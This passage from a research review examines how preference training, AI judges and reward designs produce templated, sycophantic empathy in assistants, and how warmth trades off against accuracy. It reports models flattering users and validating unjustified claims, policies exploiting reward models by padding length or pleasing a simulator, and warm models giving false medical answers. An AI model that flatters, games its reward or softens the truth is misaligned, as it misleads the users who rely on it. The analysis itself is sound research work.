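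A low β can make a model strongly favor one phrase even when raters barely prefer it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) makes this point about synonyms and gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the range of β used in practice. If 52% of raters prefer "I'm so sorry" to "I'm sorry", and the starting model is equally likely to write either, ideal training would make the model favor "I'm so sorry" by about 2 to 1 at β = 0.1 and about 3,000 to 1 at β = 0.01.

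### What the votes show about sympathy

In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The preferred replies contained significantly more emotional validation than the rejected ones. When they compared eight models with people on a separate set of advice questions, the models offered validation in 76% of their replies and people in 22%. "Sorry to hear" appeared in 9% of the models' replies and 15% of GPT-4o's.

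Their measure captures sympathetic wording more than agreement. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reports that the measure usually counts a warm reply as validating even if the reply also tells the person they were at fault. This makes it a poor test for flattery but a fairly good one for templated empathy.

Voters' preference for agreement seems to be weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) scored how far replies in three datasets agreed with the user. Most often, the two replies tied. When they differed, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in both Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment, which has voters from five countries. The preference was often strongest when agreement was appropriate, for example when the user was right. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy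 in Language Models* (2023) also found small effects in 15,000 pairs, where no single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6%.

The datasets differ most on difficult cases. When a user made an unjustified moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable reply won 23 percentage points more often than it lost in Chatbot Arena, but lost slightly more often than it won in Community Alignment. A preference for soothing replies may therefore depend a lot on who votes and what instructions they get.

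In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), the replies people found warmest affirmed the person but kept some balance. More flattering replies didn't seem any warmer to them.

### Whether preference training creates the template

If votes created the template, it should be less common in models that haven't had preference training. No published study appears to have counted empathic tactics at each stage of training. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of writing, where much of the loss of variety happens before preference training starts.

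Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked successive versions of Tulu, a 70-billion-parameter open model, to continue poems, and scored how much the continuations differed in meaning, from 0% to 100%. The base model scored 45.4%, the version after supervised fine-tuning on example answers scored 20.8%, and the version after DPO scored 10.8%. DPO halved the remaining variety, but about 70% of the total loss came from supervised fine-tuning.

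Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked two versions of Olmo 3, another open model, across 15 tasks. The version trained to reason step by step lost 62% of the base model's variety in fine-tuning and 4% in DPO. The version trained to answer directly lost 38% in fine-tuning and 23% in DPO. The first version had learned from the outputs of only two other models, which probably explains its larger loss in fine-tuning. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can raise or lower variety, depending on the model and the data.

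The example answers may also reflect earlier human preference ratings. Some of Olmo's example answers came from GPT-4, which had already been through RLHF. An assistant that imitates GPT-4's condolences could pick up a habit that GPT-4 learned from human raters.

Models may also learn templated empathy from ordinary text, before any assistant training. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for repeated sequences of parts of speech. They found 76% of the models' templates in the pre-training data, compared with 35% of the templates in human writing, and RLHF didn't overwrite them. These templates are grammatical, so templates of sympathy may not behave the same way. But condolence cards and advice columns are full of stock phrases, and a model could have learned the usual order from them.

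Using Tulu and Olmo to judge human votes has a further problem. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that a GPT judge chose the winners in Tulu's official preference pairs, while many of Olmo's pairs treat a stronger model's answer as the winner and a weaker model's as the loser. Sycophancy more than doubled in an 8-billion-parameter Tulu trained on stronger-versus-weaker pairs, but fell slightly in the official version. A policy can therefore learn the stronger model's habits even if nobody voted for them.

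Human votes somewhat favour validation and may favour typical text, and preference training can enlarge both preferences. Nobody has shown that these effects produce the particular order of tactics in templated empathy, and fine-tuning on other models' answers is at least as plausible a cause. A team that corrects only its reward model may find that the template was already in its fine-tuning examples.

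The template may also be easier to avoid than the loss of variety suggests. In the poem test, Zhang, Yu and colleagues recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety, even after DPO, by asking the model for several continuations at once, with a probability for each. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone, but they tested turning off the model's reasoning, not asking for several answers. A designer could use the same request to collect more varied condolences for preference pairs, though nobody appears to have tested it on condolences.

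### AI judges and flattery

Many teams replace some human votes with an AI judge because it is cheaper, but this can make the reward favor flattery much more. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy, and prepared a flattering and a plainer version of each answer. People chose the flattering version about half the time. Three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

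A reward model trained on the people's choices would learn almost no general bonus for flattery. If it were trained on the choices of a judge that picks flattery 80% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula would give flattery a bonus of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, more than twice the bonus for structure estimated from the Skywork pairs. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose flattery about as often as people did, so the problem was specific to the judges. However, the flattery consisted of lines like "You're absolutely right to ask", and a judge that favors such lines may not favor stock condolences as much.

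The judge's instructions can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring criteria for values such as empathy and supportiveness. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised replies that challenged the user. They then trained a small Llama model with a judge that followed such criteria. For each of 20 values, the model inappropriately agreed with users more often when the criteria favoured that value than when they favoured its opposite. The average difference was small (39.9% against 36.9%), and the largest was 6 percentage points, for supportiveness.

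The team had picked values likely to cause trouble, and 20 random values had mixed effects. The experiment still gives designers a good reason to read a judge's criteria before using them. "Shows empathy" is an easy criterion to write, but a judge can apply it by rewarding "your feelings are valid" in every reply.

### Whether stock phrases still comfort people

The best objection to all this is that people like the replies. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite two reviews of studies that compared AI and human replies. In Ong and colleagues' review, all 19 effect sizes favoured AI, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average AI reply scores higher than about 70% of the human ones. In Howcroft and colleagues' review, 13 of 15 studies favoured AI.

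Stock phrases can also do some good. Bereaved people rarely complain that they have heard "I'm sorry for your loss" before. Its familiarity shows that the speaker recognises what has happened and knows how to behave. The template could also be good practice, since acknowledging a problem before giving advice is sensible. The human writers with a background in psychology followed it far more often than the Reddit commenters did, although the instructions given to those writers may explain part of the difference.

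But these ratings don't measure what an assistant's users experience. In Study 1, the raters were reading about someone else's problem. Each rated only four to eight replies, by a mix of writers, so they had little chance to notice a formula. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect the pattern to become noticeable after several conversations, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The raters also didn't know that a model had written some of the replies, whereas an assistant's users know they are talking to one. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite three studies in which people rated the same reply as less empathic when they believed it came from an AI. This drop would affect votes between two AI replies only if it were larger for one of them. It may be, because "I'm so sorry" depends on the reader believing that someone is sorry, while a good first sentence to say to a child is useful whoever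 wrote it.

It is hard to tell comfort from flattery using ratings alone. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who found a chatbot more sycophantic also tended to find it more empathic. They disliked fawning but reacted well to excitement, and uncritical agreement was neither clearly good nor clearly bad. A high empathy score may therefore partly reflect flattery.

This evidence doesn't justify a ban on stock phrases, since one familiar sentence of sympathy probably does no harm and may help. The stronger argument against the template is that it leaves out questions and takes up space that specific help could use, as in reply B.

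### Auditing an assistant for templated empathy

An audit should begin with a few hundred real messages from several rows of the style table, including some from people who want to be heard and some from people who need urgent steps. The team then collects replies from the versions of the assistant saved after fine-tuning and after preference training, using the same prompt and length limit. If the template is equally common in both, the example answers used in fine-tuning are a more likely source than preference training.

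Next, people label the tactics in a sample of the replies. The trained labellers in Study 1 agreed fairly well on which tactics each sentence contained, but their sequences for the same reply, which were about 10.6 tactics long, differed by 3.7 edits on average. An AI labeller can process more replies, but Claude's labels were much better for advice (0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect) than for validation (0.59) or emotional expression (0.57). People should check its labels for those last two tactics, because they largely decide whether a reply matches the opening of the pattern.

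The team can then calculate how many replies match the template and how much of each matching reply it covers. Multiplying the two gives one figure for the share of tactics that follow the template:

template share = share of replies that match × average coverage of those replies

In Study 1 this comes to 0.83 × 0.85, or about 71%, for GPT-4 Turbo and 33% for the human writers. A low figure doesn't prove that an assistant is varied, because it may follow a different template. The team should therefore also compare pairs of replies to different messages and count how many tactics they would have to add, remove or change to turn one sequence into the other. If the number is small on average, the replies are repetitive, whichever template they follow. Counting repeated phrases isn't enough, because Karouzos and colleagues found that models could use more varied words while the meaning of their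 answers became more uniform.

The same labels can show whether people's votes favour the template. For each row of the style table, the team takes the preference pairs in which only one reply matches the template and counts how often that reply won. To test the reward model, the team can use counterfactual pairs. One version of reply C might open with "Whatever you're feeling is valid, and you don't have to face this alone", and the other with a plain sentence of the same length that repeats a fact from the message. If the reward model consistently scores the stock opening higher across many messages, it has learned to reward that opening.

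These counts don't measure whether repetition bothers anyone, so the team should ask people to rate many replies in sequence. One group could rate ten of the assistant's replies, each to a different message, as they read them. A second group would do the same with ten replies that follow different patterns but get similar ratings when people see them singly. Both groups should know that an AI wrote the replies, and each reader should get them in a random order. Suppose the average rating falls from 4.2 for the first reply to 3.8 for the tenth in the assistant's group, and from 4.2 to 4.1 in the other. Repetition would then have lowered the rating by about 0.3 points, which wouldn't have shown up in votes on single replies. If both groups' ratings fall by the same amount, the readers are probably just tired of the task.

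## Rewarding replies that fit the person's situation

A judge asked only whether a reply is empathetic could give full marks to Reply B in the hospice example, since nearly every sentence in it expresses sympathy. To rank Reply C first, the reward has to compare the reply with what this parent needs. But the parent isn't there during training, so someone or something has to take their place. Most published methods use another language model, which may give high scores to the same stock phrases the designer is trying to remove.

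### Scoring a reply from several perspectives

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, argue that rewarding only the wording of a reply produces templates, while rewarding only the user's reaction produces advice without much feeling. In their method, the policy writes an analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. GPT-4o-mini gives four scores, each with its own written criteria:

- Resonation is how well the analysis identifies the user's feelings, their cause and any unspoken need.
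- Expression is how naturally the reply conveys that understanding.
- Reception is how the user would probably take the reply. The judge has to imagine being the user.
- The bystander score covers usefulness, clarity, concision, neutrality and accuracy, and ignores emotional expressiveness.

With every score converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is:

empathy reward = 3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception)

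total reward = empathy reward − 0.5 · (1 − bystander score)

The first line is a harmonic mean, which limits how far two good scores can make up for a bad one. Suppose analysis and expression each score 0.8, but reception scores 0.2 because the reply misses what the person needs. An ordinary average would be 0.6, while the harmonic mean is 0.4. Raising reception to 0.4 would add 0.2 to the reward, but raising expression to 1 would add only about 0.01, so the policy gains most by improving the weakest score.

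The criteria also penalize templated empathy. A reply that relies on phrases like "It is valid to feel..." gets 2 out of 5 for expression because it sounds like a customer service agent.

Wang and colleagues took 3,000 samples from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations about emotional situations, and used GPT-4o to add a longer scenario and a short user profile to each. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on these samples and tested it on EQ-Bench3, where a language model scores emotional intelligence in complicated social situations.

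| Training of Qwen2.5 7B | EQ-Bench3 score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 60.1 |
| Imitating human replies | 38.2 |
| Imitating GPT-4o-mini's replies | 58.8 |
| General reward model (Skywork-Reward-V2) | 62.3 |
| PERM | 66.6 |
| PERM without resonation | 62.3 |
| PERM without expression | 66.2 |
| PERM without reception | 65.6 |
| PERM without the bystander score | 64.9 |

In this table, the gain over the best alternative is 4.3 points, or about 7%. The paper's abstract reports a gain of over 10% on leading baselines, but that figure matches the gain over the untrained model. The gain over the best alternative disappears when the judge stops scoring the analysis, while dropping the expression score lowers the result by only 0.4 points. Getting the model to work out the situation before it writes seems to matter more than grading its tone. The gain was smaller for a stronger model, Qwen3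 4B, whose score rose from 83.1 to 85.7.

The results from human judges are less impressive. In one study, 68 participants compared replies from PERM with replies from the model trained on the general reward model. On EQ-Bench3 scenarios, they chose PERM's reply as more empathetic 67% of the time and as better at handling the situation 72% of the time. On EmpatheticDialogues, which has ordinary emotional messages of the kind PERM had trained on, the figures were 50% and 61%, so people saw no clear advantage in empathy there. The margins of error are about 10 points.

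Two of the scoring criteria could also cause trouble. A reply gets full marks for reception only if the imagined user is grateful and eager to keep talking. The parent in the hospice example has to talk to a child tonight, and a good reply might well let them close the app. The resonation criteria reward identifying unstated feelings, which can encourage the policy to invent them. In one of the paper's examples, a mother writes that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful. The reply from PERM's model suggests that such moments can feel "a little bittersweet", recommends a candle, a book or some music, and ends with two questions. Wang and colleagues think the model has recognised how tired she is. She may be tired, but she didn't say so, and she may only have wanted to share a quiet moment.

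The bystander score partly counteracts this, because it rewards replies that rely on the text rather than on assumptions about emotions. Without it, warmth rose slightly (from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20) but the overall score fell, and the team saw fawning replies when the penalty was weak or absent. But the bystander score gives little protection against false statements. Accuracy makes up a fifth of it, so a completely inaccurate reply loses only 0.1 of the reward on that count (0.5 × 0.2), which is small given that an empathy-centred training run has already made one model less honest.

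### Letting a simulated user set the reward

PERM's judge simulates a reaction to one reply, while *RLVER* (2025) uses a whole conversation. A language model plays the user, talks with the policy, and outputs the user's emotional state after each turn, which becomes the reward. This method needs no costly human labels. It could also teach the policy to ask questions, which are rare in templated replies. A question gives little comfort at first but can lead to a much better second reply, and a reward based on the whole conversation can count that benefit.

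The medium-sized trained model matched much larger commercial models on the Sentient Benchmark and kept its general reasoning ability. The benchmark and the simulated user come from the same earlier project, so a high score may partly mean that the policy has learned what this particular simulator rewards. Wang and colleagues found a much smaller improvement on EQ-Bench3, from 60.1 for the untrained model to 61.8, which suggests that much of the gain may not carry over to a different judge. Their comparison with PERM isn't even, though, because they used the released RLVER model without retraining it on their data.

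RLVER's title calls its emotion rewards "verifiable". A program can check which score the simulator gave, but nobody has checked that a real person would feel better. If the simulator gives a higher score whenever a reply includes "you're not alone", the policy will learn to write that phrase, and the reward will rise whether or not the replies improve.

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) criticises SAGE, the framework behind RLVER's simulator, for having one model both play the user and score the conversation, which it says risks collusion. In the paper's own tests, a separate model does the judging, and the model playing the user isn't given the scoring criteria. A designer can separate the roles in the same way for training. Testing the policy with a simulator from a different developer would also help, since a habit that works with only one simulator should then stop raising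 the score.

### Working out what the person wants now

Zhang and colleagues doubt that asking users how they like an assistant to reply gives reliable answers, because what people want changes with their health, recent events and mood. Someone who asks for enthusiastic replies may want calm, practical help during a bad week. Echo-N1's reward therefore relies on a judge that reads the recent turns, infers what the user needs now, and decides whether the reply meets that need.

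The judge compares the policy's reply with a reference reply to the same message, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and rated 3 out of 5:

empathy reward = 1 if the judge thinks the reply suits this user better than the reference, otherwise 0

The training adds a second reward for sounding human. Comparing a reply with a decent one avoids having to score a condolence on an absolute scale, and it also made the reward harder to exploit. When the team used a conventional reward model, WorldPM, which had learned to reward length because the preferred replies in the training data were usually longer, the policy's replies grew until they hit the length limit. Comparing with a reference reply delayed this from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000 but didn't prevent it.

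WorldPM's accuracy did not predict this problem. It picked the better reply in 98% of the familiar test pairs and 78% of pairs with replies from a new model. The team's own 32-billion-parameter judge was safer to train with, even though it scored lower, at 93% and 69%. A designer choosing a reward for empathy should therefore run a short training trial with each candidate and read the replies.

The team built the preference data from human annotators' conversations. Gemini inferred each user's needs, wrote five replies, rated from 1 to 5, and then improved the weaker ones. The annotator who had worked on the conversation checked Gemini's judgements. This is better than using a stranger, who would tend to choose the reply they would like themselves.

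The final model, based on Qwen3 32B, succeeded in 14 of 30 long simulated conversations. The untrained model succeeded in none, and Doubao 1.5 Character, a commercial companion model, in about four. Language models judged these results. The main judge, Gemini, had also written the training replies and the references, so some of the improvement may come from imitating Gemini's version of empathy more closely. On the team's private test of persona consistency, common sense, and recall of earlier turns, the score fell from 45.5 to 34.6. Most of that loss came from supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning recovered only part of it.

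The needs a judge infers can also conflict with the user's stated preference. Someone who writes "please skip the sympathy" may sound so upset that the judge decides they need it. The explicit request should take priority, as it does in the style policy.

A simpler approach is to infer the kind of task and vary the level of empathy to suit it. In *From Measurement to Expertise*, Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025) studied 672 conversations. People said beforehand how much empathy they wanted and afterwards how much they had perceived. They wanted much more empathy for distressing situations and personal problems than for learning a skill or thinking through a work assignment. Perceived empathy correlated with satisfaction (0.64), but this doesn't show that empathy caused the satisfaction, since a helpful answer could raise both ratings.

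In their comments, users described what it was like to receive templated empathy. They disliked formal or generic language, getting the same response and solution repeatedly, and assistants that offered solutions before acknowledging how they felt. Some noticed that the empathy faded later in the conversation.

Shayegani and colleagues grouped the eight tasks into four clusters and trained a small add-on, called an adapter, for each. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the assistant's side of real and synthetic conversations so that it followed an empathy pattern for the cluster, then trained the adapters on the rewrites with supervised fine-tuning. They also built reward models to evaluate the adapters and suggest using them for reinforcement learning later. For distressing situations, Llama 3 8B scored 0.27 out of 1 without training, 0.66 with the pattern in its system prompt, and 0.87 with the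 adapter.

These scores measure how closely the replies follow the patterns the team wrote, not whether those patterns are good. In the headline result, the average gap between wanted and perceived empathy fell from 0.49 to 0.12, but the first figure comes from user ratings and the second from a reward model whose predictions correlated with such ratings at only 0.43. No users rated the adapters' replies, and the team says human evaluation is still needed.

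The patterns themselves seem to conflict with the users' comments. The instructions for distressing situations include "Always use phrases to CALM THEM DOWN" and suggest phrases such as "you are not alone, I am here to help you". The instructions for learning a skill call for a high level of empathy, although users wanted less of it there. Sorting by task can determine how much warmth to offer, but if every message in a cluster gets the same script, the assistant still relies on templates, with four instead of one.

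The useful idea is the target. Users gave a desired level as well as a perceived one, so a reward can penalise the distance between them:

warmth reward = −|perceived warmth − wanted warmth|

With this reward, extra sympathy in a question about phone plans lowers the score. Under a general empathy reward it would raise it.

### Swapping the message

A team can check whether any reward takes context into account by scoring the same reply as an answer to a different message. The invented scores below illustrate this test with the three hospice replies and two alternative messages. In the first message, the father died on Monday and the parent still has to tell the nine-year-old tonight. In the second, the user was turned down for a job after four interviews.

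| Reply | Father moved into a hospice | Father died | Lost out on a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: list of tips | 1.0 | 1.3 | −1.1 |
| B: stock sympathy | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| C: words to say | 1.5 | 0.1 | −1.2 |

Reply B does reasonably well with every message because nothing in it depends on the message. A reply that keeps its score after a swap wasn't using the context. Replies A and C both do badly when the user has lost out on a job, since advice about hospices is useless to that person. When the message changes from a move to a death, A does better than C because most of its tips still apply, while C would have the parent say that nurses are keeping Grandpa comfortable, which is no longer true.

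Since scores are only comparable between replies to the same message, B's rise from 0.6 to 1.1 doesn't mean that it suits the job message better. The test should therefore compare each reply's lead over B:

effect of context on C = [r(x, C) − r(x, B)] − [r(x′, C) − r(x′, B)]

Here x is the original message and x′ is the swapped one. For the death, this gives 0.9 − (−0.9) = 1.8. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, C would beat B 71% of the time as an answer to the original message but only 29% after the swap. For A, the same calculation gives 0.1.

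In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) apply a version of this test to general reward models by rescoring replies under wrong prompts, a generic instruction and three paraphrases of the original prompt. The paraphrases are a good control, because if rewording a message changes C's lead as much as changing its facts does, the test is mostly measuring noise. They study how to select training data and don't examine sympathy. No published experiment appears to have used message swaps to detect templated condolences.

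If Reply C kept its lead after the father's death, the reward model would be at fault. There is some evidence that reward models give too little weight to the message. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) deleted the question from reasoning problems and found that this generally had little effect on the score. Because the paper is about reasoning, the result may not hold for emotional conversations.

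*RMGAP* (2026) tests the ability more directly. It starts with four replies in different styles, such as a terse legal definition and a casual explanation for teenagers, and writes a request to suit each one. The best of three Skywork reward models averaged 70%, and an older one averaged 65%. These requests specify the desired style, which a distressed person rarely does, so matching replies to emotional messages may be harder.

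Training can include swaps as well. For the part of their reward that favours human-sounding replies, Zhang and colleagues swapped the last user messages of two conversations and left the assistant's replies in place, so that the judge had to assess whether the turns fitted together. They did this because an earlier judge that saw replies without their context was 91% accurate on the test set, but the policy it trained wrote natural-sounding replies that didn't follow the logic of the conversation.

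Some details in a message shouldn't affect the reward. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored identical replies under prompts that differed only in a demographic detail, and a Skywork reward model gave systematically higher scores when the person was white or male. That gap does no harm by itself if training only compares replies to the same prompt. But the reward model also scored a reply higher when it was paired with the prompt it was written for, which trains the policy to treat people differently based on the demographic detail. A team should therefore test swaps of details that ought to change the reply, such as a death, and details that ought not to, such as the user's race.

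### When context becomes a formula

A policy can learn to pass the swapped-message test without becoming more helpful. It could write:

> I'm so sorry that your father moved into a hospice on Monday and that you have to tell your nine-year-old tonight. Whatever you're feeling is valid, and you don't have to face this alone.

This reply only repeats the facts and adds two lines from Reply B. It still appears to use the context, because it would lose its score as an answer to the job message. Paraphrasing is already part of the usual template in AI replies, and a reward for mentioning details would encourage more of it.

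One way to catch this is to delete everything that repeats the message and score what remains. The formulaic reply would have only stock sympathy left, while Reply C would still have an opening for the conversation, advice to wait for questions, and an answer to the hardest one. Another check is to change a fact and see whether the advice changes with it. If the child were four, the formulaic reply would need only one new word, but Reply C would need simpler sentences and a shorter explanation.

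Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested what happens when an assistant mentions personal context that has little to do with the question. They asked 407 people in the UK whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a fictional flood barrier. Each participant then talked to an assistant, based on GPT-5.4, that argued against the experts. All the assistants used the same counterarguments and layout of one sentence, three bullet points and a closing sentence.

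Yazan and colleagues gave participants answers that were personalized, warm, both or neither. Personalized answers named the participant's occupation, studies or hobbies and explained the arguments with analogies from them. Warm answers praised the question and used emojis. The researchers measured persuasion as the fall in participants' confidence in the experts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Warmth alone reduced the shift by about 7.2 points, and personal context alone reduced it by about 7.1. With both, the shift was only 3.6 points smaller than with neither, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The personal references also made answers about 21 words longer. After the analysis accounted for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and context were no longer significant, but the interaction between them remained.

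Neither cue detectably changed what people decided. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. The assistant had a large influence on decisions with or without the personal cues.

This is only indirect evidence about rewards for empathy. Nobody in the experiment was upset, the decision had no personal consequences, and an analogy from someone's hobby adds nothing to an argument about flooding. But in the hospice reply, the child's age and the time of the conversation determine what would help. Lower persuasion also isn't a fault in itself, since an assistant that is less able to talk people out of expert advice may be safer.

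It does give a designer a reason not to award points for each personal detail or friendly phrase. Adding them doesn't always improve a reply, and the effect of one cue depended on whether the other was present, so testing them separately could give the wrong answer. A reward should give credit for a detail only when the reply would be worse without it. As a related safeguard, PERM's criteria give the lowest reception score to replies that bluntly list private facts about the user.

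### What context costs in privacy and labelling

A reward that favours personal context gives developers a reason to collect more of it. Echo-N1's approach involves guessing at people's health, recent troubles and emotional state from their conversations, and such guesses can be sensitive even when they are wrong. PERM's training used synthetic profiles instead of real personal data, but Wang and colleagues want to add memory and user preferences later. They call for consent, anonymisation and secure storage in real use.

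As a partial solution, Shayegani and colleagues suggest that an organisation can convert conversations into embeddings, the numerical representations inside a language model, and share only those with the people training the reward. Nobody on the training team then has to read the conversations. Embeddings can still carry private information, so they need protection too.

The simplest protection is to use less context. Reply C relies only on the parent's message. If the judge sees only the current conversation, the policy can't earn a higher reward by bringing up something the user mentioned last year. Some replies will be worse as a result, for example when a user who has already explained a bereavement has to explain it again. Before deciding whether to store older history, a team can measure that loss by comparing replies written with and without it.

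Labelling costs vary widely, and the cheap methods are cheap largely because they don't use judgments from the person who needs the reply. PERM's training took under six hours on four GPUs, and fees for the judge came to less than $30. Echo-N1 needed pairs of annotators to chat over four or five days, editors to clean up the conversations, and the original annotators to do further checks. Echo-N1 also found that Gemini could judge empathy well only with instructions thousands of tokens long, which made it too slow and expensive to use during training.

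One compromise would be to train with a model as the judge and check its choices against those of the people who wrote the messages. Suppose 200 people each describe a real problem and choose between two replies to it. If 60% prefer the new policy's reply, the margin of error is about 7 points, small enough to distinguish the result from an even split. The same 200 choices would also show how often the judge agrees with the person who wrote the message.

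## Adding warmth without losing accuracy

A reply can suit the person's situation and still be false. Suppose a user writes, "I've felt awful since Dad's heart attack. If it happens to me I'll cough hard, because that stops it, doesn't it?" Coughing doesn't stop a heart attack, and a good reply has to correct the belief without ignoring the user's fear. Ibrahim and colleagues give an example of a warm model's wrong answer, which describes coughing as "an interesting response" that can sometimes provide relief. A reward for warmth alone could give that answer a high score. The designer needs to know how much accuracy tends to fall as warmth increases, and which reward formulas prevent the loss.

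### How much accuracy the warm models lost

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewrites and compared each one with its original version. The models wrote free-text answers to questions about general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MedQA) and conspiracy theories (Disinfo). The researchers then repeated the questions with an added sentence that described the user's feelings or gave a wrong answer that the user believed.

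| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a much larger range, 10 to 30 points. None of these averages comes near 30. The average for plain questions is below 10, as are the averages for the four tests, which range from 4.9 points on TriviaQA to 8.6 on MedQA. The paper doesn't explain which comparisons the abstract's range covers, but its upper end can only describe particular combinations of model, test and message. A designer should typically expect 5 to 12 points, depending on what the user discloses. That is still a lot, because the original models got only 4% to 35% of the answers wrong.

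Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies than the originals (734 characters on average, against 877), but adjusting for length only reduced the gap from 7.43 to 6.99 points. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

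In the most important check, the researchers trained three of the five models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, and were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79% of the comparisons. This suggests that the warm tone caused the extra errors, since fine-tuning on the same conversations with cold replies didn't cause a similar increase.

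The researchers compared only 50 of the 3,667 warm rewrites with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, GPT-4o could have changed the facts in up to about 6% of the rest, by the rule of thumb for a sample with no failures. Some of the errors may therefore come from training on softened facts rather than from the warm tone. A team that makes its own warm rewrites should check many more than 50.

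### Whether warmth or fine-tuning did the damage

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that most of the loss in accuracy comes from a mismatch between the training data and the tests. Fine-tuning on long, casual conversations could make a model worse at short factual questions, whatever the tone. To test this, they collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and a small DeepSeek-R1) on three versions of the replies: unchanged, warm, and adapted to the type of request. They also built warm and adaptive versions of a smaller set of 4,803 examples that matched the tasks in their tests.

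The table averages their results over the three models. The factual tests are TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA. MASK measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, for example when someone asks for an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax.

| Training data | Change on factual tests, in points | Change in honesty on MASK, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, replies unchanged | −6.3 | −3 |
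| Conversations, warm replies | −5.9 | +5 |
| Conversations, adaptive replies | −5.8 | +20 |
| Task-matched, warm replies | −0.6 | −15 |
| Task-matched, adaptive replies | −1.9 | +2 |

Training on unchanged replies lowered scores on the factual tests as much as training on warm ones did, and on some other tests it lowered them more. DeepSeek's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82% to 55% after training on unchanged replies and to 59% after training on warm ones. So in these models, a loss of accuracy after training on warm replies is poor evidence that warmth caused it.

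This doesn't overturn the result from the cold rewrites, which Shi and colleagues don't discuss. Their criticism cites the preprint of the Nature paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), which already reported cold versions of two models, and the published paper added GPT-4o. All three cold models were larger than any model Shi and colleagues fine-tuned, and smaller models may lose general ability more easily, as the 8-billion-parameter Llama did on the knowledge test. There was no cold version of that Llama, so no model of the same size has had both controls.

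Shi and colleagues also trained on about five times as many conversations, counting repeats, and at twice the learning rate that Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models. More training can cause more general forgetting, which makes an effect specific to warmth harder to detect. Shi and colleagues also tested their models on multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, and a warm model has less opportunity to soften the truth when it only has to pick an option.

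The cold control is imperfect because being direct and concise could improve accuracy by itself. For GPT-4o, the researchers also had to use a lower learning rate for the cold version than for the warm one, which makes that comparison less fair.

Warmth probably caused part of the accuracy loss in the larger models, while ordinary fine-tuning caused most of it in the small ones. Someone could settle this by training the larger models separately on unchanged, warm and cold replies with the same settings, then testing them all in free text. Until then, any team that trains for warmth should also train a version on the same data with the original tone. Otherwise, it could blame warmth for damage that the data would have caused anyway.

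The task-matched results support the mismatch explanation less strongly than they seem to. The matched set was less than a third the size of the conversation set, so some of the improvement may come from training less. The matched set also included training questions from GSM8K, MedQA and other benchmarks used in the tests, and there was no version with a neutral tone.

On MASK, task-matched warm training lowered honesty in all three models, from 0.50 to 0.27 in Llama, from 0.31 to 0.22 in Qwen3 and from 0.68 to 0.55 in DeepSeek. The test has only 125 prompts, so the fall in Qwen3 could be due to chance, but the fall in Llama almost certainly isn't. MASK scores were also erratic in these experiments, since training on unchanged conversations doubled Qwen3's score and cut DeepSeek's by more than a third. Still, honesty fell in all three models after warm training, so the paper's results don't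 rule out warmth as a cause.

### Adapting the tone to the request

The adaptive version of the task-matched training data was close to a style table, with a tone for each type of task: direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm for correcting users, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. Only 17% of the examples were warm.

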